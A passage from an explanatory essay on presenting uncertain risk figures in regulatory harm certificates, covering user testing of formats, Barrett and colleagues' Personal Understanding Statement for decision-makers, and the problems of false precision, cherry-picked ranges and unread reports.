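Freeman and colleagues did this quickly. They interviewed six members of the public and seven family doctors about what people wanted to know. They then showed drafts to members of the public in four rounds of four to eight interviews, changing the designs between rounds while larger surveys ran. A misreading that one reader in five makes has a 59 per cent chance of turning up in a round of four interviews, and an 83 per cent chance in a round of eight. Interviews like these are good for finding common mistakes, but only a survey can measure how common they are.

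The surveys could use Weinstein and Sandman's criteria, which Freeman and colleagues adopted as a starting point. One criterion is that people who face a larger dose of a hazard should see a larger risk. To test this, a developer could give one group of readers the certificate for the plants and another group a version with every figure ten times as high. If both groups judge the plants equally dangerous, the format has failed in the same way as the single probabilities in the insurance experiments. Another criterion is that people who face the same risk should respond similarly, which ranges make difficult.

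### Can the decision-maker explain it?

A good average score doesn't show that the official who signs the licence understands the certificate. Barrett and colleagues think this problem is getting worse because developers work under time pressure and AI systems can now write convincing safety documents that no human has understood. They propose a "Personal Understanding Statement", in which the person responsible claims to understand enough to make a particular decision and gives evidence for it.

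The statement covers four things: the argument that the system is safe, the system and its surroundings, the decision, and the reasons for framing the decision that way. For each, the decision-maker should be able to do five things:

| Ability | Possible test for the plant regulator |
|---|---|
| Reason | Explain why the highest value comes from the most pessimistic model |
| Explain | Describe the certificate to a colleague, who must then restate it without help |
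| Predict | Say what happens to the figures if engineers rule out the pessimistic model |
| Challenge | Find an error that an expert has planted in the certificate |
| Revise | Say what would have to change before the licence could cover 10,000 plants |

The prediction test is harder than it looks. Removing the pessimistic model lowers the highest value for one plant from 1,000 to 40 in a billion, a factor of 25. But if the engineers are 99.9 per cent certain of their models, the figure that allows for model error falls only from 11 to 10 in a million. A regulator who expects that figure to fall by a factor of 25 has not understood the assumption row. Barrett and colleagues suggest recording the prediction before seeing the answer, so that nobody can adjust it afterwards. A suitable planted error would be writing "per person" instead of "per plant", since published papers have made similar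 mistakes.

Decision-makers may rely on someone else's understanding if they can justify doing so, but they must list what they don't understand and say whether the decision depends on it. The plant regulator could accept not knowing how the verifier computes its bound if independent experts had checked the method. Not knowing where the 1 in 100 figure came from would be more serious, because that figure determines most of the risk that remains after allowing for model error. The regulator would then have to find out, justify trusting someone who knows, or refuse to decide.

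Nobody has shown that the method works on real decision-makers. Four researchers spent 12 weeks applying it to a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. They wrote the tests, and criteria for passing some of them, but didn't take them. Writing the statements made them admit to gaps, even though they had built the safety argument themselves. One of them listed three gaps about that argument, and the decision depended on all three. It is unclear who would examine a senior official, or how far trust can be passed along. Barrett and colleagues imagine a chief executive who relies on a technical director, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers.

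### False precision, cherry-picking and unread pages

Critics say that numerical risk estimates make guesses look like measurements. Benford and colleagues reply that experts who feel a single figure is too precise should widen it into a range that reflects what they know. Hart and colleagues limit probabilities to one or two significant figures. The plant certificate follows these rules. It gives "between 2 and 100 in a million" after allowing for model error, and it labels the inputs as judgements.

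This reply assumes that experts know how uncertain they are, but Benford and colleagues warn that experts tend to be overconfident. The engineers' figure of 99 to 99.99 per cent could easily be too high. Formal methods for questioning experts can reduce the bias, though they take time. Leaving the number out is worse, because readers will then usually assume that the models can't be wrong. There is also some evidence that numbers help people. Trevena and colleagues report that, in trials of leaflets and other aids for patients, people who saw numerical estimates were 1.7 times as likely to judge their risk accurately as those who didn't. Those patients' risks were much larger than 1 in a million.

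The objection that ranges invite cherry-picking is correct. The developer's supporters can quote the lowest value in the one-page report, 2 in a billion, and its opponents can quote the highest, an accident every week. In studies that Hart and colleagues review, people's prior views had less influence when a graph showed which values in a range were more likely, or when the range was centred on a best estimate. The plants' engineers can't say which values are more likely or give a best estimate. A regulator could require, as a condition of the licence, that the developer never publish the lowest value without the highest. This wouldn't bind opponents or newspapers, but they could distort a single number as well.

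Few people will read a full report. EFSA publishes more than 500 assessments and reports a year and writes news stories or other explanations for only about a tenth of them. Officials may be more interested than the public. According to EFSA's *Uncertainty in scientific assessments*, risk managers from the European Commission and national authorities said at a 2021 workshop that accessible information about uncertainty was useful. But the workshop was EFSA's own training event, and nobody reported how much of such information they read.

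The Reactor Safety Study shows the danger of putting a number in the summary and its limits in the technical volumes. Hart and colleagues ask that headlines express the same degree of certainty as the assessment behind them, and Benford and colleagues want a short account of the uncertainty in the executive summary. For a harm certificate, a regulator could go further and make the single page the legal document. The developer would then have to state on that page any assumption it wanted to rely on, so people who read nothing else would still see it.
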